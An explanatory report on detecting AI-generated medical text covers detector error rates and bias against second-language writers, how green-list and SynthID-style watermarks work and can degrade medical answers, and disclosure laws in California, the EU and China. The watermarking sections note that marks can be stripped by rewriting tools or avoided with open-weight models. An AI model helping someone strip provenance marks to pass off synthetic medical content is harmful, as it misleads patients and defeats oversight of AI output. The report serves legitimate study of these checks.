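The scores mostly rose as AI contributed more, but the same heavily edited introductions averaged 45% on one detector and 12% on another. Even "light" editing, which checked only spelling and punctuation and which many journals would allow, tripled ZeroGPT's average score. Cheng and colleagues advise editors not to rely on these tools alone.

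Researchers and companies also disagree about how to label such texts. Desai and colleagues counted the prose of any human text that a model had edited as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one of their sources changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing. The two definitions conflict so often that Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on edited texts. AI-drafted replies that clinicians have edited raise the same difficulty.

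Ordinary changes to a text can also cause detectors to make mistakes. Shill and Nandi argue that researchers usually alter only the generated texts when testing detectors, although people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and formatting software. They applied the same alterations to human and generated texts and ran nine freely available detectors, each set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. In the worst case, a detector flagged every altered human text. Cleaning up the text first solved part of the problem. The test did not include Pangram or GPTZero, and some of the alterations were changes no normal writer would make, so the worst case is little evidence of how detectors would treat a doctor's everyday messages.

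### Doctors who write in a second language

Many doctors write to patients in a second language, and early detectors often misclassified second-language writing as AI-generated. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the eighth-graders', as Al Ali and colleagues recount.

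Limited vocabulary seems to have been part of the reason, because it makes a text more predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that false flags increased when ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the American essays. That experiment isn't conclusive, because ChatGPT had edited the essays before they were tested.

All seven detectors flagged the same 19.8% of the Chinese students' essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about 3%. Agreement from a second or third detector is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, because different detectors may wrongly flag the same writing style. McGraw's client had relied on several detectors.

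Newer detectors do better, though some still wrongly flag non-native writers more often. Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on the same essays in 2025, and it wrongly flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the Americans'. Its scores had almost no relation to how predictable the essays were, so something else must have caused the errors. In Czech, neither Plagramme nor two detectors the researchers built showed a consistent bias. Second-language writers of Czech made so many grammatical mistakes that their essays were less predictable than native speakers'.

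The most reassuring evidence comes from real applications to a US master's programme in public policy. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have influenced them. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram for 0.3%, even though each applicant had submitted about five. The researchers found no sign of a higher rate for international applicants or people who had taken an English test, though these applicants probably wrote better English than the students in the 2023 study. The low rates also count only the clearest verdicts as AI. Both detectors made many more mistakes when "mixed" labels were included.

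Free detectors vary widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 documents, mostly academic, that second-language writers had sent to a professional editing service, which employs one of the researchers. On the documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 openly available detectors ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple measure of word predictability. Whether an honest writer is flagged may therefore depend mainly on which detector someone uses. The study can't show bias against second-language writers, because it had no native speakers' documents for comparison.

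Professional editing by humans raised one detector's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. A doctor who pays an editor to correct their English could therefore become more likely to be falsely flagged by one hospital's detector and less likely to be flagged by another's.

Turnitin reported that its detector made significantly more mistakes on second-language writers' work only when texts were shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most of a doctor's messages would be shorter than that. The paper also mentions anecdotes of people and detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI.

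### What a flag can justify

Detectors are most useful for estimating how much of a large collection is AI-generated, because users can correct for known error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The first detector in the website example flagged 950 of the 10,000 answers, or 9.5%. The formula gives (9.5% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%) = 5%, which is the true share, even though half of the individual flags are wrong. This estimate is accurate only if the error rates are known. If the false positive rate on this website were 3%, the detector would flag 7.6% of the answers, and someone who still assumed a 5% false positive rate would estimate the true share at only 2.9%.

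Texts from before ChatGPT are a good way to measure a detector's false positive rate, provided they are the same kind of text as those being checked. Isley and colleagues had three years of essays from before ChatGPT, which is good reason to believe their estimate that 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) similarly tracks articles in the journal *JAMA Network Open* over time. Estimates are less reliable where many people use AI only to polish their writing. Pangram's maker announced that 21% of the reviews for a 2026 AI conference were fully AI-generated, but Saha and colleagues warn that this probably includes reviews that people wrote with some help from AI.

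Defenders of detectors can also reply that a flag need only prompt a closer look. That is a fair answer to the base-rate problem, as long as the closer look brings in new evidence. Rereading the text adds little. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, admissions officers reached an AUROC of only 0.70 when measured against GPTZero's verdicts. Cheng and colleagues' five raters, all researchers in the field, picked the correct description out of five 19% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. A reviewer would learn more from earlier drafts, the hospital's log or asking the doctor.

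General-purpose models can help by quoting the passages that made a text look AI-generated, so the reviewer at least has something to check, but their reasons are sometimes poor. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations occasionally cited a pre-2022 date as proof that a person wrote the text. When they did so for human-written texts that a model had reworked, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

NeurIPS, a major AI conference, rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) to one of its 2026 tracks for substantial AI use, based partly on detector results. Saha and colleagues explain why this may be defensible even though the detector, Pangram, wrongly flags about 3% of polished reviews. The conference rejected papers only when Pangram flagged a large share of their passages, and many false flags in one paper are unlikely unless the author's style causes them all. It also considered authors' declarations and patterns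 in the submissions.

A single medical answer offers no such protection, since it is usually one short passage. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026), written after a public accusation that AI had written a prize-winning short story, examines what a detector's measured accuracy means for its verdict on one text. For a doctor's answer, it means fairly little without more information. A false positive rate is an average over the test texts, and the doctor may write more briefly than the people who wrote them, in a second language, or with a grammar checker. A flag is a reasonable ground for asking the doctor how they wrote the answer, but not for removing it or reporting them to an employer.

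## Can medical text be marked as AI-generated when it is written?

Yes, a company can make its model leave a hidden pattern, or watermark, in the words it picks. Google and Anthropic now do this for most of their models' text, and OpenAI has begun to do it in the European Union. Checking for a watermark can keep false accusations very rare, whoever the writer is. But strong watermarks caused medical errors in tests on freely available models, and anyone can avoid a watermark by using a tool that doesn't add one.

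### Green words and red words

A model picks each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, and a watermark changes how the software makes that pick. Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025), in *Factuality Beyond Coherence*, describe the best-known method, the green-list watermark. For each new token, the software:

1. combines a secret key with the preceding text and uses the result to start a random number generator;
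2. uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, often of equal size;
3. raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, δ, which multiplies its probability by e^δ before the software scales the total back to 100%;
4. picks a token using the new probabilities.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance of coming next. If "grey" is green, "overcast" is red and δ is 2, the chance of "grey" rises to 88%. The lists change with the preceding words, so "overcast" will have the advantage in some other sentence, and readers don't notice the changed odds.

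Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a finished text. A person writing without the key will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The z-score measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √[T × γ × (1 − γ)]

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If 130 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.5, the number expected by chance is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.07, so z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or 4.2. Text written by a person would score at least that high about once in 90,000 times.

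Short answers give much weaker evidence. If 50 of 77 tokens are green, the share is still 65%, but z is only 2.6, which human-written text would reach about one time in 230. On the health website in the earlier example, a threshold that low would wrongly flag about 40 of the 9,500 human answers. Using a threshold that produced no false flags, Hastuti and colleagues detected the green-list watermark in at least 89% of passages of about 200 tokens, but in only 9–57% of summaries under 100 tokens, depending on the model.

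A watermark detector's false positive rate depends on chance rather than writing style, which is a big advantage over ordinary detectors. A doctor who writes simple, predictable English has no more green tokens than anyone else, as long as the software counts repeated phrases only once.

### Tournaments between words

Google's watermark, SynthID, settles each choice of word with a tournament. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of the same method. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, traces it back to a scheme that he proposed at OpenAI in 2022. (InfoQ (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a green-list one, but Anthropic is the better source on its own product.)

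In principle, the software draws a large number of candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can appear many times. It uses the key and the preceding words to give each token a secret score of 0 or 1. It then compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. It repeats this with the remaining candidates, using new scores each round, until one token is left. In practice, the software calculates the result without making every comparison. To check a text, it recalculates the scores and tests whether the chosen tokens had high scores more often than chance predicts.

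Suppose "grey" has a 60% chance, "overcast" has 40%, and there is one round:

| Secret scores | How often this happens | Chance of "grey" |
|---|---|---|
| Both words have the same score | 50% | 60% |
| Only "grey" scores 1 | 25% | 84% |
| Only "overcast" scores 1 | 25% | 36% |

In the second row, "grey" is chosen unless both candidates are "overcast", which has a 16% chance. In the third, it is chosen only if both candidates are "grey". The average chance of "grey" over the three rows is exactly 60%, the same as without a watermark.

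Researchers call a watermark "distortion-free" if, averaged over all possible keys, each word comes up as often as it would without the watermark. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues presented an early one in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Anthropic compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is just as random for the players, but someone who knows pi can later recognise where the moves came from.

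The promise applies only on average, and a watermark still changes which words appear in a particular answer, as generating the answer again would. The promise also depends on new random scores for every choice, but the same key and preceding words always give the same scores. Entering more than two candidates in each match makes the watermark easier to detect, but the promise then no longer holds. With three candidates per match, the average chance of "grey" in the example would be 58.8%.

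### When only one word is right

A drug name often has no substitute. Hastuti and colleagues point out that such terms are often low-entropy, meaning that the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next token. A watermark that pushes the model towards a different token may therefore cause a mistake.

Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to "pantoprazole", a drug that reduces stomach acid, as the next word, and 1% to a wrong name. If the right name is red and the wrong one is green, the chance of the wrong name rises to 7% with a δ of 2 and 17% with a δ of 3. The lists sometimes favour the right name instead, but averaged over every possible split, a δ of 2 still raises the error rate from 1% to 2.3%. A distortion-free watermark would leave the average at 1%.

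Anthropic says its watermark is sparser in factual passages because the model has fewer acceptable word choices there. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, the only acceptable next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark can't affect the choice. There is less protection for a dose or a laboratory value, because the model may assign substantial probability to several numbers when only one is correct, and the watermark could influence which one it writes.

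### Do watermarks make medical answers worse?

Hastuti and colleagues were the first to test watermarking on medical text. They had small medical models continue passages, answer patients' questions and summarise questions, with and without four kinds of watermark. GPT-4o rated the watermarked text 3–37% lower, depending on the task and the watermark. In one example, a passage about decongestants, the unwatermarked continuation mentioned only the decongestant pseudoephedrine, while the watermarked one also mentioned amphetamine, the antidepressant amitriptyline and sciatica.

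The average ratings don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that watermarks often damage facts more than fluency. With watermarking, ratings fell by 11.1% for factual accuracy, 11.6% for coherence and 12.4% for relevance. Automatic comparisons with human-written text found hardly any difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text.

In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (July 2026), Rieff, Staab and colleagues called Hastuti and colleagues' findings unreliable. They objected that the study did not prompt the models in the chat format they were trained on, stopped the output after 25 tokens, and had no matched unwatermarked text for measuring hallucinations. The second objection appears to conflict with the original paper, which describes outputs of about 200 tokens for two of the three tasks. The third is partly fair. The study did use GPT-4o to compare watermarked with unwatermarked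 text, but it counted newly introduced diseases by comparison with human writing. The findings also call for caution because the main model, Meditron-7B, dates from 2023 and is very weak by current standards.

Rieff and colleagues ran a much larger test, with five watermarks and 18 models, seven of which could also read medical images. The models answered multiple-choice medical exam questions and explained their reasoning. For the detailed comparison, the researchers aimed for the weakest watermark setting that caught at least 99% of watermarked answers while flagging 1% of unwatermarked ones. They used Gemini 3 Flash to look for errors in the explanations. A physician checked 650 samples and agreed well with Gemini about invented terms, but only moderately about real terms used wrongly.

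Watermarking mostly left exam scores about the same but often made the explanations worse. With a strong SynthID watermark, the share of answers in which Microsoft's Phi-4 reached the right option through flawed reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Watermarked models invented the term "Pentaprazole" and wrote of "plutonium channels" in cells instead of potassium channels. One answer recommended beta blockers over another type of heart drug for people with chronic obstructive lung disease, which is wrong because beta blockers can narrow the airways. Invented terms rose from 1.5 to about 41 per 100 questions in Lingshu-7B, a small medical model that reads images.

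The damage depended heavily on the strength of the watermark. These are the results for Phi-4 with SynthID:

| Candidates per match | Watermarked answers detected | Exam score | Correct answers that contained a confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 81.5% | about 12% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 81.2% | about 14% |
| 3 | 84.5% | 80.8% | about 14% |
| 4 | 97.2% | 80.0% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 79.3% | 25.0% |

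The often-quoted rise to 26.3% comes from the last setting. SynthID normally uses two candidates, which did little harm to Phi-4's answers but let the researchers detect the watermark in fewer than half of them. A hospital or regulator would therefore have to choose between a watermark that does little harm and one that is nearly always detectable, at least with this model and answers of a few hundred words.

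Strong SynthID raised the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning only from 8.1% to 9.3% for Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B, and Google's Gemma 4 31B showed no increase. The worst results came from small models and models specialised in medicine, which is a problem because a hospital that wants to keep patients' data in its own building might well choose one of those. The results are weaker evidence about Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, because Rieff and colleagues could add their own watermarks only to models they could download.

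The researchers suspect that much of the harm happens when a model settles on an interpretation. To test this, they began a model's answer to a kidney question with a misleading description of the tissue. Without a watermark, this lowered accuracy only from 64.0% to 60.7%. With a watermark, accuracy fell to 43.5%. A small change from the watermark at that point could lead the model to base the rest of its answer on a clue it would usually dismiss. The experiment used only three questions, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

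Rieff and colleagues tested the green-list watermark on four reasoning models, which write out long working notes, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. Watermarking the notes as well as the answer made the reasoning less precise and more repetitive, and at the strongest setting increased the total length by 36–69%. Watermarking only the final answer avoided this. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 94.6% without a watermark, 94.1% with a strong watermark on the answer alone, and 77.1% with the same watermark on both the notes and the answer. Detection was almost as good when only the answer was watermarked, at 98.8% compared with 99.5%. Since readers usually see only the answer, there is little reason to watermark the notes.

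### Errors when the right answer is on the page

Exam questions make it hard to distinguish errors caused by a watermark from gaps in the model's knowledge. In October 2026, Ye, Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* by giving the model a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. They asked it 1,000 questions with and without each watermark, then subtracted the number of answers the watermark corrected from the number it made wrong. Each watermark was strong enough to be detected 90% of the time, with a 1% false positive rate.

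| Watermark (on Llama 3.1 8B) | Net loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Green list | 12.9 |
| DiPmark | 6.8 |
| Gumbel-Max | 3.7 |
| SynthID-style | 2.7 |

The green-list watermark affected numbers and dates most. In one case, the passage gave a patient's blood sugar as 145–162 mg/dL, with a peak of 210 and a night-time low of 78. The watermarked answer gave 145–160, a peak of 200–210 and a low of about 73, which a patient would have no reason to doubt.

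Ye and colleagues identify two ways a watermark can cause errors. It can push the model away from the right token directly. It can also do so indirectly, because the model continues from the altered words and then attends less to the source passage. The researchers tested the indirect effect by switching the watermark off whenever the next token was a fact. Attention to the passage still fell, and it fell further later in the answer. After about 70 tokens, this decline caused most of the errors.

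The study proposes a remedy for each cause. The first collects the names, numbers and dates in the source passage and exempts them from the watermark. The second increases the model's attention to those facts. At a 90% detection rate, the first remedy cut the green-list watermark's loss from 12.9 to 2.4 points, and the two together cut it to 0.9. At a 98% detection rate, the loss fell from 22.3 to 6.3 points.

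The remedies would suit a tool that summarises a patient's record, since the record contains the facts to protect. They would help less with a chatbot that has no source text to take those facts from. Leaving predictable words unmarked isn't enough to protect the facts. SWEET, a watermark that works this way, lost 15.0 points, more than the ordinary green-list watermark, because many of the facts were in places where the model was uncertain, which is where SWEET adds its mark.

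The study tested open models, not live products, although its subtitle refers to "production watermarking", and its passages were not clinical records. The companies' own evidence is more reassuring. Anthropic reports that watermarking had no effect on Claude's text in internal tests. It adds that when Google served watermarked text to some Gemini users, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for unwatermarked text. But such ratings would miss most of the errors that worry Ye and colleagues, because someone who reads a wrong blood sugar figure in a clear, friendly answer will probably still give it a thumbs-up. The most useful test, which only the companies can easily run, would have doctors check thousands of medical answers from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT with the watermark on and off.

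### Who watermarks text today

The marking of AI-generated text has changed quickly, mainly because the European Union's AI Act now requires companies to mark it. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) still listed OpenAI's text watermark as an unreleased research project.

Google puts its SynthID watermark in most of the text its AI generates, according to Information Age. A thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, confirms that this includes text other companies' software gets from Gemini.

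Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models covered, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and says the mark may be unreliable on several older ones if a developer changes certain settings. Regulators, fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and some other organisations can apply to use the detection tool, but patients can't yet check a text themselves.

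OpenAI waited longer to watermark its text. In 2024 it worried that people could easily get round a watermark and that it might discourage non-native English speakers from using AI as a writing aid, BTW Media reported. In October 2026 it announced a watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only for users in the EU. Developers elsewhere can opt in, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026), so a company that builds a health chatbot on OpenAI's models outside the EU can decide whether to mark the answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", and Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) notes that editing weakened the mark in OpenAI's own tests.

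The limit to Europe leaves a large gap, because ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* reports a consumer survey from the second quarter of 2026 in which 50% of people used ChatGPT, about 40% Gemini and about 10% Claude.

### What a detected watermark means

Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's tool can show only whether Claude was probably involved. To check a health post thoroughly, a platform would need access to every company's detector.

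A watermark also doesn't show who worked out the medical advice. If a doctor writes a patient's instructions in Spanish and has Claude translate them into English, the translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every English word, even though all the advice came from the doctor.

Detection is less predictable when AI only proofreads a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that human writing could trigger the detector after Claude had only proofread it. Two days later, Anthropic explained that after a light edit, Claude may have chosen too few of the words for the watermark to be detectable. Both can be true, since the result depends on the length of the text and the number of changes. For AI-drafted replies, a watermark might survive in a message that a clinician barely edited and disappear from one that the clinician mostly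 rewrote. That roughly matches what a patient might want to know, but the result wouldn't show how much of the work the clinician did.

### Signed records for images and video

A file can also carry a signed record of its origin. The main standard is C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), and its records are called Content Credentials. The software that makes or edits a file adds a note that it did so, computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs both with a private key. Other software can then use a public key to confirm who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

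Unlike a text watermark, a signed record can be checked without statistics and can hold details such as which tool made the file. Some cameras also produce signed records, so a doctor could publish a video with evidence that a real camera recorded it. That may become more useful than evidence that other videos are fake.

The signed record can be lost because it is attached to the picture rather than part of it. OpenAI warns that people can strip it out, and that uploading, resizing or taking a screenshot can remove it by accident. OpenAI therefore also adds a SynthID watermark to its images, which is part of the picture. A SynthID watermark, not a signed record, exposed the Facebook video of "Dr Alejandro Gómez" described earlier.

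Neither kind of mark shows whether the person in a video is a doctor. A camera's signed record would be just as genuine if the person filmed were an actor in a white coat.

### What goes unmarked

Watermarking is hardest to ensure for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The software that runs a model normally adds the watermark, so people who run a model on their own computers can leave that step out. In the studies by Rieff and Ye and their colleagues, the downloaded models' text had a watermark only because the researchers added one. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and colleagues, proposes altering the model's parameters so that its text carries a watermark whatever software runs it. A developer would have to do this before releasing the model, and it would not affect the copies people already have.

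Rewriting can also remove a watermark. MIDiA Research reports that a free tool for stripping Claude's watermark appeared within 24 hours. Anthropic accepts that replacing every word removes the mark, but adds that the result is arguably no longer AI-generated. That argument is reasonable if a person does the rewriting, but much less convincing if someone has an unwatermarked model rewrite Claude's answer, which takes seconds.

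These gaps matter most when people want to hide their use of AI. A clinic using ordinary commercial software will often watermark its text without trying to, but someone who runs a network of synthetic doctors has good reason to choose a model that doesn't add watermarks.

Not finding a watermark is poor evidence that a person wrote a text. Suppose AI wrote 900 of 1,000 health posts, half of them with tools that add a watermark. A check for every company's watermark that detects 90% of the watermarked posts would find 405. AI would still have written 495 of the remaining 595 posts, or 83%.

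## What must be disclosed by law and by platform rules?

In California and the European Union, a clinic can usually send an AI-drafted reply without mentioning AI if a clinician has reviewed it. The rules on AI-generated doctors are stricter. The EU requires a visible label on most videos of them made for business, and California bans AI systems from posing as licensed professionals. Nearly all these rules rely on people to disclose that they used AI.

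### Messages from a clinic in California

California's AB 3030 has applied since 1 January 2025, according to the *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*. The law covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout a chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments, bills and other office matters are exempt. AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* reproduces the law's text.

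A much larger exemption covers any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed". The law doesn't define either word or require the clinic to record who reviewed the message or how long it took. The reviewer doesn't have to be the patient's own doctor, or even a doctor, because the definition of a provider includes members of the other licensed health professions.

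There is a reasonable case for this exemption, since a clinician who has checked a message can take responsibility for it, and patients would soon ignore a notice that appeared on everything. But the exemption removes the notice from messages sent under the name of a patient's own doctor, where patients least expect AI. In practice, the notice means that nobody checked the message. A message without one could have been written entirely by a doctor, or drafted by AI and approved by a nurse. The simulation with 20 physicians showed that reviewers often miss errors in such drafts.

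The state's medical boards handle violations of the rule by doctors, and licensing agencies handle those by facilities and clinics. *California AB 3030* (Wrigley, 2024) reports that a facility can be fined up to $25,000 per violation and may face action against its permit. Patients have almost no way to notice a breach, so a case would probably start with an employee, an inspection or the clinic's own software logs.

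AB 3030 covers messages but not medical decisions. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the state's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to tell patients that they use AI in their practice. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis and then explains it in their own words does not have to disclose the use of AI under either law.

### AI systems that pose as doctors

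A second California law, AB 489, covers false claims to hold a licence. The governor approved it on 11 October 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) lists it as a non-urgent bill, so it took effect on 1 January 2026, the usual date for such laws.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from using a protected professional title in the system's advertising or functions. It also bars them from using any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use counts as a separate violation. The relevant professional board enforces the law and can seek an injunction.

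A chatbot that introduces itself as "your licensed physician" clearly breaks this law. A video of a synthetic doctor is a harder case, because someone who made it with an ordinary video generator could argue that viewers are watching a film, not using an AI system, and that a white coat and a stethoscope are not a "term, letter, or phrase". A court might reject both arguments. California's older laws also make it a crime for unlicensed people to use certain medical titles, and these laws could be used against the person behind the account if that person can be identified.

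Enforcing AB 489 often takes no special software. The Medical Board of California advises people to check that whoever is treating them online has a current state licence, and to file a complaint about any person or AI system impersonating a provider. A licence search exposes an invented doctor, whether played by an actor or generated by AI. It doesn't help with a deepfake of a real doctor, whose licence is genuine.

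In December 2025, New York passed a law requiring advertisers, from June 2026, to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning AI-generated people who are not recognisable as anyone real. This definition fits an invented doctor in a supplement advertisement quite well. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, and applies only to advertisers who actually know that the performer is synthetic. Illinois went further, but only for mental health. In August 2025, it banned companies from offering or advertising therapy by AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

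### The EU's four duties

In the EU, the main rules come from Article 50 of the AI Act. It distinguishes providers, which put AI systems on the market, from deployers, which use them professionally. Four of its duties matter for health content:

| Who must act | What they must do | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | It is already obvious |
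| Provider of a system that generates content | Add a machine-readable mark and a way to detect it | Standard editing, such as minor corrections |
| Deployer that makes a deepfake | Label it visibly or audibly | Lighter rules for evident art, satire and fiction |
| Deployer that publishes AI text to inform the public | Label it | A person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

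Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, with one postponement. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law that amended the Act, gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. It did not postpone the duties to label deepfakes and published text.

Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 need no label. This exempts many of the synthetic doctors that Maldita.es found, because they were already online by then. For text, the date of first publication matters, so an article that a model wrote in July 2026 needs a label if it first appeared in September.

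The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets each duty. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. Most of the translations are now online. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

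### Is an invented doctor a deepfake?

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing" persons, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. An altered recording of David Taylor-Robinson clearly qualifies. Someone who makes a video of an invented doctor might claim that the definition doesn't cover it, because the doctor resembles no existing person.

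The European Commission rejects that reading and counts anything that exists or could plausibly exist, specifically including realistic AI-generated avatars and personas. It is enough that part of the foreseeable audience, such as elderly viewers, would take the video for real, even if the maker didn't intend to deceive anyone. This interpretation suits the law's purpose of preventing deception, but it goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of "existing". If the Court of Justice disagreed with it, most of the synthetic doctors described earlier would need no label.

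The label must be clear to viewers without any special tool, so a hidden watermark isn't enough. A line in the terms of use doesn't count either.

The duty also applies to people outside the EU who post deepfakes on the open internet, but not to purely personal use. The Commission's example of personal use is someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money this way counts as a professional. An account that sells e-books must therefore label its deepfake doctor, but a hobbyist who posts the same video need not. Accounts that sell nothing and are still collecting followers fall between these two cases, and their owners will presumably claim to be hobbyists.

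### Articles about health

The rule on text covers articles that inform the public on matters of public interest, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists public health among them. In one example from the guidelines, a lifestyle website uses AI on parts of an article comparing diets for a disease in middle-aged women. The website must label the article unless the exemption for human review applies.

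That exemption is much stricter than California's. People with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count. A person or company must also take legal responsibility for publishing the text, and readers must be able to find out who that is and how to contact them. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review, the exemption lapses.

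This rule doesn't apply to a chatbot's answer to one user, because the answer is not published text. It also doesn't apply to a patient who pastes the answer into a forum, because that is personal use. Article 50 gives the forum's readers no protection beyond any hidden mark the model left in the text.

### The code of practice and the fines

Companies can show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. By 18 November 2026 it had 266 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft (European Commission, 2026). Providers that sign agree to combine digitally signed metadata with invisible watermarks (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Signatories that publish text commit to having policies for human review (IRIS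 Legal Observations, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Companies that don't sign have to prove their compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from regulators.

Providers must also offer a means of detection, and the Commission thinks it should be available to people who may come across the content. Anthropic restricts its text detector to approved organisations, which seems to conflict with the Commission's view. Regulators will have to decide whether this restriction is acceptable while the technology is new.

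National authorities do most of the enforcement, on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can file one. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A business that makes €200,000 a year from a synthetic doctor could therefore be fined at most €6,000 for breaking the labelling rule, which is unlikely to deter it. Consumer protection law, which bans misleading advertising, may be a stronger deterrent.

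Article 50 doesn't oblige social media platforms to label videos that other people upload, because the platforms are not deployers of those videos. The Commission only encourages them to preserve existing marks and help users spot AI content. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create, and it lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one measure.

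### China makes platforms look for AI content

China puts more of the work on platforms. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Users who post AI content must declare it. Platforms then have to check each file and choose one of three labels:

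- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as generated.
- If the metadata contains no such mark but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being generated.

The third label makes detection part of the law. Its wording, "suspected", fairly describes what a detector's flag means, given the weaknesses of detectors. But a doctor whose genuine video receives that label may still lose viewers.

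Users can ask an AI service for a version without the visible label. The service must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Investigators can use these records, which neither California's law nor Article 50 provides for. The measures leave penalties, including fines, to existing laws.

China also has rules specific to medicine. Its 2022 rules on online consultations forbid AI software to impersonate or replace a doctor and ban automatically generated prescriptions. In August 2025, the internet regulator and health authorities told platforms to verify the credentials of accounts that post medical explainers and to have those accounts label AI-generated material.

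### What platforms and journals ask for

TikTok, YouTube and Meta introduced their main labelling rules in 2023 and 2024. All three first ask uploaders to disclose AI-generated content, but they also add labels when they find a signed record or a similar signal in the file.

| Platform | What the uploader must disclose | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Realistic AI-generated images, audio and video | TikTok can label or remove the post |
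| YouTube | Realistic altered or synthetic content | YouTube can add a label, remove the video or stop the channel earning money |
| Meta | Photorealistic video and realistic audio that someone created or altered digitally | Meta can add a label or penalise the account |

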